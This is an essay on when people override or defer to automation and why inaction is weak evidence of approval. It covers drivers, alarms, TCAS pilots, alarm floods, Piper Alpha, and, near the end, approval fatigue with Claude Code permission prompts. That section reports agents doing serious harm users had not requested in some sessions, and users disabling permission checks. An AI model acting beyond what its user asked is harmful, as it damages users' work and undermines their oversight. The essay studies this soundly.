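Operators tend to judge a machine against their own ability, because the alternative is usually to do the job themselves. In *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation* (1994), Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. Participants could leave each controller on or do its work by hand. They also rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

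People generally used automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when the reverse was true. Lee and Moray built a statistical model from these two ratings and each person's general leaning towards automatic or manual control. It accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variation in how much people used the three controllers. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of plant, they had found that trust fell when a fault appeared and took time to recover.

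Under Lee and Moray's rule, operators take over when they rate their own skill above their trust in the controller, so a takeover alone doesn't show how much they trust it. For example, an operator who rates their trust in the controller at 7 out of 10 and their own skill at 8 takes over, while one who rates the controller at 3 and their own skill at 2 leaves it on. Someone who saw only the controls would conclude that the first operator trusted the machine less, although they trusted it far more.

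The rule describes a tendency, and it comes from a plant where nobody could get hurt. The choices may also have partly caused the ratings, since a person who controls a pump by hand gets better at it and may become more confident. But what drivers say about real cars fits the basic idea that people compare the machine with themselves.

### Why drivers stop using assistance

Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2025), in *Disuse of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS)*, interviewed 35 American drivers who had used level 2 systems for more than six months. They use "disuse" to mean both switching a system off in a particular situation and habitually avoiding it.

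Many of the drivers distrusted their car's ability to detect hazards and react to them. One doubted that current technology could detect how fast a child might run into the street. Others worried about rain, roadworks or lane changes in heavy traffic. Some seemed to be comparing their trust in the car with their confidence in themselves, as Lee and Moray describe. One driver believed they could get through traffic faster than the car, and another felt no need for assistance.

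Some of this distrust was well founded. One driver's car started driving into a construction area before the driver regained control. Other drivers distrusted the system because they didn't know what it could do. One said they had no idea how far ahead the car could see on hilly or winding roads, and would feel better if they knew that it also used map data. Better information might change this driver's behaviour even if the car drove the same way.

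Other complaints clearly expressed disapproval. Drivers said the car took slip roads too fast, changed lanes too late, or accelerated and braked so hard that it made them sick. Some found it embarrassingly slow at four-way stops. One driver switched the system off because people in nearby cars might mistake its driving for the driver's own.

Some drivers gave reasons that fit neither category. One accepted that the car would be able to see more than they could, but still wanted to be cautious because any accident would be their fault. Others said they would feel morally responsible for hurting someone even if the law did not hold them responsible. These drivers may think the car drives well and still refuse to let it drive near a school. Lee and Moray's comparison leaves out this sense of responsibility because it concerns only who would do the job better. It also leaves out the drivers who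 took control because they enjoy driving.

When drivers talk about trust, they don't always mean trust in the car. One driver explained taking over near children by saying, "I don't trust kids."

Disapproval can also turn into distrust. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite Ma and Zhang's finding that drivers trust a car less and take over more often when its driving style doesn't match their own. If a few unpleasant bends lead a driver to take over in every bend, an observer who treated each takeover as a new objection would count the same opinion many times.

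The interviews can't show how common each reason is. The researchers were looking for kinds of reason, and they recruited only people who had used the systems for at least six months. This excluded drivers who tried the assistance once and never used it again, who may be the most distrustful.

### Responding to alarms and to silence

*Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance with an alarm from reliance on it. Compliance is acting as the alarm directs when it sounds, and reliance is taking no precaution while it is silent. A control-room operator who closes a valve when an alarm sounds is complying with it. An operator who doesn't check the pressure gauge because no alarm has sounded is relying on it.

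The distinction implies that a false alarm should make people less willing to comply with alarms, while a miss, in which the alarm stays silent during a real hazard, should make them less willing to rely on silence. If so, we could work out from an operator's behaviour which kind of error had made them distrust the alarm.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007). They had 32 students do a tracking task while monitoring a system for failures, which an automatic aid pointed out. Some aids tended to give false alarms and others to miss failures. As predicted, misses seemed to reduce only reliance. But false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt the students' overall performance more.

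False alarms may lead people to check the gauges even when the aid is silent. A likely reason is that people notice a false alarm at once, because it interrupts them for nothing, and may conclude that the aid is generally poor. An operator who keeps checking the gauges while the alarm is silent may therefore never have known it to miss a problem.

Researchers disagree about how far false alarms lead people to ignore real ones (the "cry wolf" effect). Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found strong evidence for it in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995). About 90% of their participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were genuine, so if a quarter were genuine, they would answer about a quarter of all alarms. The other 10% or so answered nearly all the alarms or almost none.

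Matching, or answering alarms at the rate at which they are genuine, is a strange strategy when the alarms all look alike. If each is equally likely to be genuine, the best response to one is the best response to all. Someone who matches may answer one alarm and ignore the next three without changing their mind about the hazard or the alarm. An observer can therefore learn something from the overall response rate, but nothing from which alarms the person ignored.

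Evidence from real work is less worrying. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. Nearly half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but they showed no sign of ignoring true alerts or responding more slowly. Controllers had often dealt with the conflict before the alert sounded.

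This is perhaps because controllers can look at the radar screen and see for themselves whether two aircraft are converging. Operators who can't check can judge an alarm only by its record. The controllers also show that an unanswered alert needn't reflect distrust, since the operator may already have solved the problem. An operator may also leave an alarm unanswered because dozens are sounding at once and there is no time to respond to them all.

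### When most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if the hazard is rare. Suppose a chemical plant has a dangerous gas leak on one day in 1,000. The plant's detector sounds on 99% of days with a leak and on 2% of days without one. Over 100,000 days, we would expect:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No leak | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
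| Total | 2,097 | 97,903 | 100,000 |

The detector is right on 98% of days, yet only 99 of its 2,097 alarms are genuine, or about one in 21. If *p* is the probability of a leak on any given day, *h* the share of leaks that set off the alarm and *f* the share of safe days on which it sounds, then the probability of a leak when the alarm sounds is

*hp*/(*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With the numbers above, only 4.7% of alarms are genuine. There are so many safe days that false alarms far outnumber genuine ones. For half the alarms to be genuine, the plant would need to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

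An operator should shut the plant down when the chance of a leak exceeds their stopping threshold, which depends on how bad they consider a needless shutdown compared with a leak. If they consider a leak nine times as bad, their threshold is 10%, so they should carry on when an alarm means a 4.7% chance of a leak. Shutting down at every alarm would cause 1,998 units of loss from needless shutdowns, while ignoring every alarm would cause 891 units from leaks. A second operator, who considers a leak 99 times as bad, has a threshold of 1% and should shut down at every alarm.

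Both operators want to avoid leaks and have the same accurate belief about what the alarm means. The first would ignore it because they consider it a poor reason to shut down, and the detector's record of about 20 false alarms for every genuine one justifies that opinion. To an observer, though, it would look as though they didn't care about leaks or didn't understand the detector.

The same operator has good reason to rely on the detector when it is silent, since the probability of a leak is then about one in 98,000. So low compliance and high reliance can both be sensible responses to the same detector.

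Ignoring an alarm altogether is harder to defend than not shutting down. The alarm raised the probability of a leak from 0.1% to 4.7%, so a check is probably worth making if it takes little effort. Suppose a worker then reports a smell that is ten times as likely on a day with a leak as on a day without one, whether or not the alarm has sounded. The odds of a leak rise from 99:1,998 to 990:1,998, a probability of about 33%, so the first operator should now shut down too. We would learn much more from whether an operator looks into an alarm than from whether they stop the plant when it sounds.

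### Collision warnings in the cockpit

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft using signals from their transponders. If it calculates a risk of collision, it first gives a traffic advisory to help the pilots look for the other aircraft. If the risk grows, it issues a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction about climbing, descending or levelling off. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate their instructions so that they don't send both aircraft towards the same height.

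Pilots must follow a resolution advisory at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do something else. Some Airbus autopilots can fly the manoeuvre automatically, but on most aircraft the pilots do it by hand, so a pilot who does nothing is overriding the system's advice.

TCAS issues some advisories that turn out to be unnecessary. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance from the airlines' trade association IATA and the European air navigation organisation EUROCONTROL, explains that TCAS doesn't account for the pilots' intentions or the height to which a controller has cleared them. If an aircraft is climbing fast towards a cleared height 1,000 feet below another aircraft, TCAS may issue an instruction to level off even though the pilots were about to do so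 anyway. According to Olszta and Olson, who analysed 36,689 American advisories, some aviation organisations want fewer advisories of this sort.

Even so, most pilots get few chances to learn from false alarms. The radar data that EUROCONTROL analysed contained 1,256 first advisories in more than nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,200 hours, so a pilot might go years without one. If pilots distrust advisories, they may have picked up the distrust from colleagues or from the milder traffic advisories, but they can hardly have learned it from daily false alarms, as plant operators do.

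### How often pilots follow the advice

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of EUROCONTROL's radar recordings from the busiest European airspace to measure how often pilots followed collision-avoidance advisories. They kept the 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, long enough for a pilot to respond. They excluded one type they couldn't assess, then compared each aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed the advisory required. By this method, pilots followed 38% of the advisories, responded too weakly to 24%, responded excessively to 5%, and flew in the opposite direction in 34% of cases.

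That last figure mostly reflects how the method works, and does not mean that a third of pilots did the reverse of what they should. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a statement from the international associations of pilots and controllers (IFALPA and IFATCA), repeated the figure and called the trend alarming.

The designers of TCAS assume that a pilot takes five seconds to react to a first advisory and then changes the aircraft's vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second. Consider an aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when the pilot receives an instruction to level off. If the pilot responds exactly as the designers assume, the vertical speed after eight seconds is

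2,100 − 483 × (8 − 5) = 651 feet per minute.

The aircraft is still climbing, so the first method can class the response as opposite even though the pilot has done everything right. This is common. More than 90% of the responses classed as opposite were to instructions to level off. For instructions to stop climbing, the share classed as opposite fell from 42% at eight seconds to 14% at sixteen. Michalski and Drozdowski examined these cases and found that most were late responses rather than reversals.

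They therefore tried a second method, which allows for the time a pilot needs to react and change speed. It counts a response as opposite only if the pilot has changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction. Even by this method, pilots had followed only 55% of the advisories after eight seconds. They had responded too weakly to 31%, not at all to 9%, and in the opposite direction to 1%. Pilots did worst with instructions to climb or descend. After eight seconds, they had followed only about a quarter of these by the first method and just under a third by the second.

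Pilots report much better compliance. In an online survey of 3,800 pilots for EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), 1,321 reported how many resolution advisories they had received in the previous five years. The total was 2,048, counting "three or more" as three. Of these pilots, 194 had been involved in at least one advisory that the crew could not follow or did not follow precisely, but only 139 said how many. EUROCONTROL assumed that the rest were similar and estimated that there were 229 such advisories, or about 11% of the total.

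The gap between 11% and the 62% implied by the first radar method seems enormous, but the figures measure different things. The survey also asked what the pilots had done when they didn't follow an advisory, and we can multiply those answers by 11% to make a rough comparison:

| Response | Radar, first method | Radar, second method | Pilots' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 89% |
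| Too weak | 24% | 31% | 4% |
| None | Not counted separately | 9% | 5% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% | 1% |

Pilots report making no response or the opposite response to about 6% of advisories, fairly close to the 10% found with the second radar method. The pilots' reports and the radar data differ much more on weak responses. A pilot who climbed a little too slowly probably remembers following the advisory, but the radar study counts that climb as a failure.

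Other differences may also matter. The survey was worldwide, whereas the radar covered part of Europe. Surveyed pilots had to remember events from up to five years earlier and admit to something that usually breaks the rules. The survey also included very short advisories, which the radar study left out. The lower figures seem more relevant to what pilots think of the system, because a pilot who responds weakly has accepted that the aircraft should climb, even if they respond too slowly or gently.

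Weak responses can still be dangerous. In close encounters where the system instructed a pilot to descend, the vertical gap averaged 393 feet when the pilot followed the instruction, 336 feet when the pilot responded weakly and 250 feet when the pilot did not respond. These averages come from five, three and nine encounters respectively, so they are only suggestive.

### Why pilots don't follow it

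Michalski and Drozdowski did not study pilots' reasons, but the survey did. Pilots gave 131 reasons for not following an advisory:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Had the other aircraft in sight, or avoided it by eye | 45.0% |
| The advisory ended before they could respond | 15.2% |
| Close to the ground | 10.7% |
| Did not trust the system | 4.6% |
| Approaching parallel or closely spaced runways | 4.6% |
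| A controller's instructions contradicted the advisory | 3.8% |
| Heard on the radio that the other pilot was reacting | 3.0% |
| Other reasons | 13.0% |

EUROCONTROL estimated that about 38% of these decisions might have been legitimate. Some pilots were close to the ground, had a more urgent warning or were near the limits of what the aircraft could do, all of which the rules allow for. Others had no time to respond or were approaching neighbouring runways, where aircraft are supposed to be close together. EUROCONTROL also included advisories that pilots considered false, and based on its totals, these must be the six cases in which the pilot did not trust the system.

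Distrust seems rare if we count only those six. But the pilots who preferred to keep the other aircraft in sight may, like Lee and Moray's participants, have compared their trust in the automation with their confidence in themselves. They could have trusted TCAS a good deal and still trusted their own eyes more. This is a guess, because nobody asked the pilots to rate either one, but it would explain why so few named distrust as the reason.

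Seeing the other aircraft is a poor reason for a pilot to disregard an advisory. IATA and EUROCONTROL warn pilots that the aircraft they see may not be the one that triggered it. Even if it is, a pilot is unlikely to judge its path accurately in a few seconds. The rules require the pilot to follow the advisory anyway, and EUROCONTROL does not accept a sighting as a valid excuse for not doing so.

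Pilots are more likely to see the other aircraft at low altitude, which fits the survey, in which 46% of the advisories that pilots didn't follow occurred below 3,000 feet, compared with 13.5% of those they did. But in the radar study, pilots above 29,000 feet followed only 14% of 28 instructions to climb. Michalski and Drozdowski take this as evidence against the common view that pilots don't follow advisories because they have seen the other aircraft. However, most of those responses were too weak, and a pilot who climbs too gently may not have decided against the advisory.

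Some pilots may simply have been unprepared. Of those who hadn't followed an advisory, 58% said their simulator training warned them when one was coming, compared with 46% of those who had followed one. The difference suggests that training with expected advisories prepares pilots poorly for unexpected ones, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### Sharing the machine's goal but not its information

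EUROCONTROL describes a case in which the crew of a business jet, descending to land, saw a small Cessna ahead. TCAS issued an instruction to climb. The crew kept descending because they had the Cessna in sight, but they hadn't realised that it was descending too. The two aircraft passed at the same height, 0.2 nautical miles apart. If the crew had climbed, the aircraft would have passed more than 250 feet apart vertically.

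The crew wanted to avoid the Cessna, which was also the purpose of the advisory. They overrode the system because they thought they had better information about where the Cessna was going. If someone had told them it was descending, they would presumably have climbed.

In another case, the crew of a Boeing 777 received an instruction to descend through the height of a business jet that was climbing below them. Such an instruction depends on a prediction that the aircraft will have swapped heights before they meet. The captain saw the jet on the display and thought that descending would bring the aircraft closer together, so the crew levelled off instead. The aircraft passed half a nautical mile apart horizontally and 100 to 200 feet apart vertically. The captain accepted the system's information about where the jet was, but rejected its conclusion that descending was safer. EUROCONTROL attributes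 the decision to a lack of training.

Operators can also override an alarm because they trust someone else more. *TCAS RA Survey*, an article in SKYbrary, describes a 2011 incident over Switzerland in which the crew of a small jet followed a controller's clearance to descend while TCAS was directing them to climb. They passed an airliner with 50 feet of vertical separation, and neither crew saw the other. The investigators could not explain why experienced pilots had done this. Nothing suggests that the crew cared less about avoiding a collision than the designers of TCAS did.

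A learning system that treated these overrides as preferences would wrongly conclude that pilots like to pass closer to other aircraft than TCAS recommends, and it might then reduce its safety margins. A display that made the Cessna's descent obvious would have helped the business-jet crew more, as would better training in why a crossing manoeuvre works for the Boeing captain. Where pilots are right that an advisory is unnecessary, the system should issue fewer such advisories. This is one aim of TCAS's successor, ACAS X, which uses a probabilistic model of where aircraft are likely to go.

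Sometimes an operator accepts the machine's information but doesn't follow its instruction because of another danger. One regional jet had broken off its landing while an Airbus was taking off beneath it, and TCAS directed the jet to descend. Its pilot could see the Airbus and wanted to avoid it, but thought that descending would bring the jet dangerously close to the ground. The pilot turned right instead and passed half a nautical mile behind the Airbus.

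The reasons behind a late response can be harder to separate, because a radar recording shows only that the aircraft levelled off late. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common belief that pilots instructed to level off often wait until they reach the height a controller has assigned them. One pilot might wait because they know they will stop 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, information that TCAS doesn't have. Another might accept that there is some risk but think it too small to justify a sudden manoeuvre that could throw a passenger off their feet. The second pilot disagrees with how the system's designers weighed safety against comfort.

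## Workload, and what it means when nobody intervenes

A pilot who climbs too late after a collision warning may have doubted the warning or been busy with something else. Workload, the demand that tasks place on an operator's limited attention and time, can make operators switch off a machine that was helping them or keep them from stopping one they would have wanted to stop.

### Too busy to use the machine, or to stop it

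Supervising a machine takes effort because the operator has to set it up, check that it is doing what they intended and correct it when it isn't. According to earlier research cited in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, people with a high workload may switch off automation even when it is reliable and accurate.

Suppose an automatic controller takes 40 seconds to set up and check, then saves the operator five seconds of work a minute. It makes up that time in eight minutes. On a quiet shift, the operator can easily spare the 40 seconds. When a pump has failed and three other jobs are waiting, they may control the level by hand because they can't spare the time now, although they know the controller would save them time within the hour. They may think the controller is excellent, even though an observer might take their manual control for distrust or a complaint.

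High workload can also delay an intervention. Researchers have studied this mostly in cars that ask the driver to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers on a simulated motorway with no emergency. The median takeover time, from the request to the driver taking control, was about four and a half seconds when the drivers had nothing else to do and about six seconds when they were reading a magazine. An observer who stopped watching after five seconds would have concluded that more than half the readers had chosen not to intervene.

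Drivers who have less time to take over respond faster but tend to drive less smoothly and safely, according to *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles* (Karimi, Barbin and colleagues, 2025). Karimi and colleagues also describe a 2017 experiment by Zeeb and colleagues in which mental load from a second task made drivers slower and clumsier when they took over by steering, but had no significant effect when they took over by braking.

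The control a driver uses can also affect how quickly and safely they take over. In an experiment by Karimi and colleagues, 30 people rode in a simulated car that drove itself at 110 km/h and gave them five seconds' warning of two crashed vehicles round a bend. The researchers randomly assigned each driver to take over with the pedals, the steering wheel or a button. Drivers who used the pedals generally took over faster and more safely, while those who used the button took longest and came closest to a collision. The size of the difference is uncertain because only about ten drivers used each control. But it can hardly reflect what the drivers thought of the car, since they didn't choose their control.

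Habit plays a part too, as de Winter, Verschoor and colleagues (2024) found in *Once a driver, always a driver*. In one session, 38 Porsche employees drove a simulator by hand. In another, they watched a comedy series while the car drove itself, and had to take over six times. How closely they followed other cars and how quickly they changed lanes when driving by hand predicted how they behaved when they took over. So a gentle or leisurely takeover may partly reflect the driver's usual style.

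A low workload can also cause problems. De Winter and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who stop paying attention to the driving have little to do and lose track of the situation, and may then face a high workload just when they need to step in.

### Alarm floods

In a control room, the machine itself can create the workload that prevents the operator from intervening. A single fault in a chemical plant may disturb flows, levels, pressures and temperatures in a dozen vessels. Each measurement has its own limit and alarm, which may make sense when only one thing goes wrong. But a fault that disturbs many measurements at once can set off hundreds of alarms within minutes, and the most important one may scroll off the screen.

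Industry bodies have set limits on how many alarms an operator should have to handle. The best-known guide, EEMUA 191, comes from a British association of companies that use engineering equipment. It rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. According to the guide, an operator should be able to manage up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset, but will very probably give up on the alarm system if there are more than 100 in that time.

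The American standard ISA-18.2 similarly treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator as a flood, and recommends that plants spend less than 1% of their time in that state.

Both documents came out after an explosion that showed why such limits are necessary. On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The staff shut down most of the refinery but kept running the unit that breaks heavy oil down into lighter products. A valve that should have drained one of the unit's vessels was shut, though the control system showed it as open. The vessel filled until liquid overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, where the refinery burns waste gas, and one of these pipes broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, roughly five hours after the trouble began. The explosion injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

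Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which investigated the accident, found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or about one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had split them evenly, each would have had about 125 in ten minutes, more than 12 times the level at which a flood begins. The causes listed in HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* include the excessive number of alarms, which made the operators' response less effective, and screens that gave no overview of the process.

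If an operator needs 20 seconds to read an alarm and decide what to do about it, one operator can deal with 33 alarms in 11 minutes, and two can deal with 66. Two operators therefore could not have considered the other 209 of the 275 alarms, however skilled or conscientious they were.

In a typical control room, a horn sounds and a light flashes until the operator presses a button to acknowledge the alarm, and the system logs the time. On a quiet shift, the press usually means that the operator has read the alarm. If they then do nothing, they have probably decided that nothing needs doing. When alarms flood in, the operator may press the button repeatedly to silence the horn because they can't think or hear a colleague over it. The log will still record each alarm as acknowledged, and an investigator could easily conclude that the operator understood and dismissed the warnings.

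This differs from the "cry wolf" effect, because an operator may believe every alarm and still have no time to respond. Other evidence can help show whether the operator made a decision or was only trying to stop the noise. An operator who opened the vessel's display before pressing the button had probably read the alarm, while one who acknowledged 15 alarms in four seconds can't have read them all.

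The operators' failure to shut the unit down is harder to interpret. HSE also lists attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, which suggests that someone wanted it to carry on. But the control system was showing a shut valve as open. Someone who wanted to keep running a unit that seemed recoverable may not have wanted to keep running one that was filling with liquid that couldn't get out.

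### The argument from silence

People often assume that an operator who lets a machine carry on is content with it, and some learning algorithms count silence as approval. The argument is that the operator could have stopped the machine and didn't, so they approved of what it was doing. It depends on at least five premises about the operator:

1. They saw what the machine was doing.
2. They understood it, including what it was likely to lead to.
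3. They had time to respond.
4. They could stop it cheaply.
5. They felt free to stop it.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. An operator who thinks there is a 4% chance of harm, and would stop the machine only at 5%, will let it run despite disliking the risk. Their inaction shows at most that their objection was too weak to outweigh the trouble of stopping. In practice, at least one of the premises is usually false.

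### Drivers who didn't take over

Drivers sometimes fail to intervene even when the car asks them to. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2023) describes a simulator study in which 18 of 216 takeovers, or about 8%, ended in a collision. An expert driver watched the recordings and sorted these failures into five groups: the driver did not brake, took over too late, did not take over at all, was too immersed in another task, or had problems with the car's interface.

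Nobody would infer that these 18 drivers approved of the collision. The immersed drivers may not have noticed the danger. Those who took over too late wanted to intervene but ran out of time. Those who struggled with the interface may have seen and understood the danger and tried to respond, but they couldn't do so easily.

The collision makes the mistake obvious. If the same immersed driver had failed to notice the car drifting uncomfortably close to a lorry, but there had been no crash, the recording would show the driver sitting calmly through the manoeuvre. A system that learned from that recording might conclude that the driver didn't mind passing close to lorries.

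The expert sorted the failures by what was visible on video, and an immersed driver may look much like one who saw the hazard but expected the car to handle it. The second driver's failure to intervene would reflect trust in the car, but not approval of what it then did.

### Landings that the rules forbade

As an airliner comes in to land, the crew should have it on the right path, at the right speed and in the right configuration by a set height. If they don't, the approach is unstable, and airline rules require a go-around, in which the crew break off the landing and climb away. About 4% of approaches are unstable, but crews go around on only about 3% of those, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). At those rates, 10,000 approaches would include about 400 unstable ones, and crews would continue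 about 388 of them.

For *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), the Foundation surveyed pilots and managers around the world online to find out why pilots continue unstable approaches. Pilots were often poorly aware of the risks of continuing, which casts doubt on the premise that they understood the situation. Many also thought the criteria for a stable approach were unrealistic. These pilots may have known that the approach was unstable by the rule and continued because they thought the rule was wrong.

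A go-around also takes extra time and fuel, and crews reported that about one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Losing control of the aircraft is more likely in a go-around than in other phases of flight. Blajev and Curtis conclude that a crew should go around only when continuing would be riskier, which is the same trade-off as in an emergency stop.

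A pilot who lands from an unstable approach may well dislike being 15 knots too fast. If they considered a go-around at all, the landing shows only that they preferred continuing to going around. Offering them a third option, such as a longer final approach, might reveal that they never approved of the fast one.

The pilots' judgement may often have been mistaken. The Foundation studied 16 years of runway excursions, in which aircraft left the runway, and found that a go-around could have prevented 83% of them. Blajev and Curtis add that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents, but this figure is less convincing. It comes from multiplying 83% by the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing, which is valid only if a go-around would prevent those accidents as often as it would prevent runway excursions. The Foundation also acknowledges that its own criteria may encourage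 go-arounds from approaches with very little risk, and it has proposed new ones.

Whether pilots feel free to go around is harder to judge. Blajev and Curtis found that the industry had come to accept crews breaking the rule, that managers were largely uninvolved, and that pilots communicated poorly with each other about the decision. A first officer who wants to go around may say nothing because nobody else ever does. Each pilot may then take the other's silence as agreement.

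These cases show that a failure to intervene can be extremely common without being good evidence of approval. Pilots continue 97% of unstable approaches, so an observer with only the flight data might conclude that pilots like them. However, pilots often fly the last part of an approach by hand, so they are partly judging themselves as well as the machine.

### The platforms that kept producing

On the night of 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, shared its export pipeline and kept pumping oil after the first explosion. Some of the oil flowed back onto Piper Alpha through a valve that had apparently failed to close tightly. According to Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* (2018), this oil fed a fire beneath the platform's gas pipes, which then burst.

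On Claymore, the decision to continue belonged to the platform's manager. The operations superintendent, who worked under the manager, wanted to stop. SINTEF's *Rammebetingelser som bakenforliggende faktorer for ulykker*, a Norwegian research institute's study of the conditions behind major accidents, reconstructs the sequence from the public inquiry led by Lord Cullen:

| Time | What happened | Response on Claymore |
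|---|---|---|
| About 22:00 | Claymore learns of a fire and explosion on Piper Alpha | The manager thinks Piper Alpha can control it |
| About 22:15 | A nearby support ship describes the fire; the superintendent asks to shut the main oil line | The pipeline pressure is steady, so the manager continues |
| 22:20 | The telephone system fails; the superintendent raises a shutdown again | Production continues |
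| 22:30 | The superintendent hears that people are in the sea, sees a glow in the distance and asks again | The manager continues, believing fire pumps can control the situation |
| About 22:50–22:55 | After a huge explosion, the superintendent shouts to the manager to ask head office about shutting down | The manager finally decides, or receives an order, to stop |
| About 23:00 | | A gradual shutdown begins, taking about ten minutes |

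The production record alone would show an hour of pumping with no sign that anyone objected, though the superintendent had objected four times. The superintendent saw the danger, understood enough of it and had time to respond, but evidently didn't feel free to stop production without the manager's agreement.

The manager's silence is more ambiguous. He couldn't see Piper Alpha from Claymore at first, the equipment that should have sent readings from the other platforms had failed, and the pressure in Claymore's own pipelines looked normal. He also believed that Piper Alpha's pumps could fight the fire, but Macleod and Richardson report that the platform's own system put no water on it. He may have wanted to protect Piper Alpha as much as anyone and misjudged how much protection it needed.

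But Cullen concluded that the manager was unwilling to take responsibility for shutting down. The manager testified that he had made the decision himself, while a director onshore testified that he had ordered it. The manager could have been both mistaken and unwilling to take responsibility. A mistaken belief seems enough to explain the first quarter of an hour, but less so with each request from the superintendent. Neither explanation implies that he approved of sending oil to a burning platform.

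The risks of stopping also mattered. An emergency shutdown would have taken effect at once, but SINTEF notes that staff on Claymore chose the gradual method to avoid compressor problems. Even after deciding to stop, they were weighing the harm of continuing against damage to equipment.

It is uncertain how much difference an earlier shutdown would have made. Cullen thought the gas pipe from Tartan would probably have burst later if the other platforms had stopped before 22:20, but was less sure about the effect of stopping after that. Macleod and Richardson think that shutting the oil lines would probably have helped, but that nobody could have released the pressure in the gas lines quickly enough to matter.

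Occidental, the company that ran Piper Alpha, had a permit system that was supposed to prevent workers from starting equipment that others were repairing. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that the inquiry criticised the company for treating the absence of reported problems as a sign that all was well. Workers had often departed from the procedure, and witnesses later said they were dissatisfied with the information passed on between shifts. On the night of the disaster, operators apparently restarted a pump without knowing that someone had removed its safety valve, which probably caused the first explosion.

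### Approving nearly everything

Users of AI agents face a much milder version of the control-room problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. It waits for an answer, so the user has time to decide. The user can refuse with a keystroke and presumably feels free to do so. If not intervening ever means approval, it should here, especially as the user has to click "approve".

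Yet people approve so many requests that they may stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue" and reports that users accepted 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. The increase may reflect changes in the agent or in who uses it, so it doesn't show that people had become less careful.

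If 97% of commands were safe and useful, a user who read every word would approve 97% of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Measuring how carefully people read requires knowing which requests they should have refused.

Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

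The decline suggests that the testers' main problem was inattention rather than a lack of knowledge, since someone who can't recognise a dangerous command should miss it equally often at any point. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people who got through more than 50 requests may have been hasty from the start. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

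Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The comparison is rough because a model graded the harm and people who choose manual approval may do different work. Still, the 6.3% shows that a session with manual approval can include harm the user didn't explicitly request.

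Many users avoid the requests altogether. By Anthropic's count, 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These users may value checking commands but find that it takes too much effort, like the operator who has no time to set up a controller.

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have used the automated check by default. A user who doesn't object to a command in such a session may never have seen it, so their silence reveals even less about their preferences than a hurried approval would.

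### When silence is informative

Defenders of the argument from silence could reply that these cases show only that *some* silence is uninformative, which seems right. When stopping is easy and the operator is known to be paying attention, silence does carry some information.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They evidently read many of the plans and feel free to refuse them, so a user who lets a plan go ahead has probably considered it. We don't know how many bad plans they miss, because nobody has planted bad plans to find out.

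How much silence reveals depends on how often the operator would have intervened if something had been wrong. Let *q* be the probability, before we see the operator's response, that a command is one they would refuse if they understood it. Let *a* be the chance that they refuse such a command in practice, and assume that they never refuse any others. After they approve a command, the probability that they would have refused it on reflection is

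*q*(1 − *a*)/(1 − *qa*).

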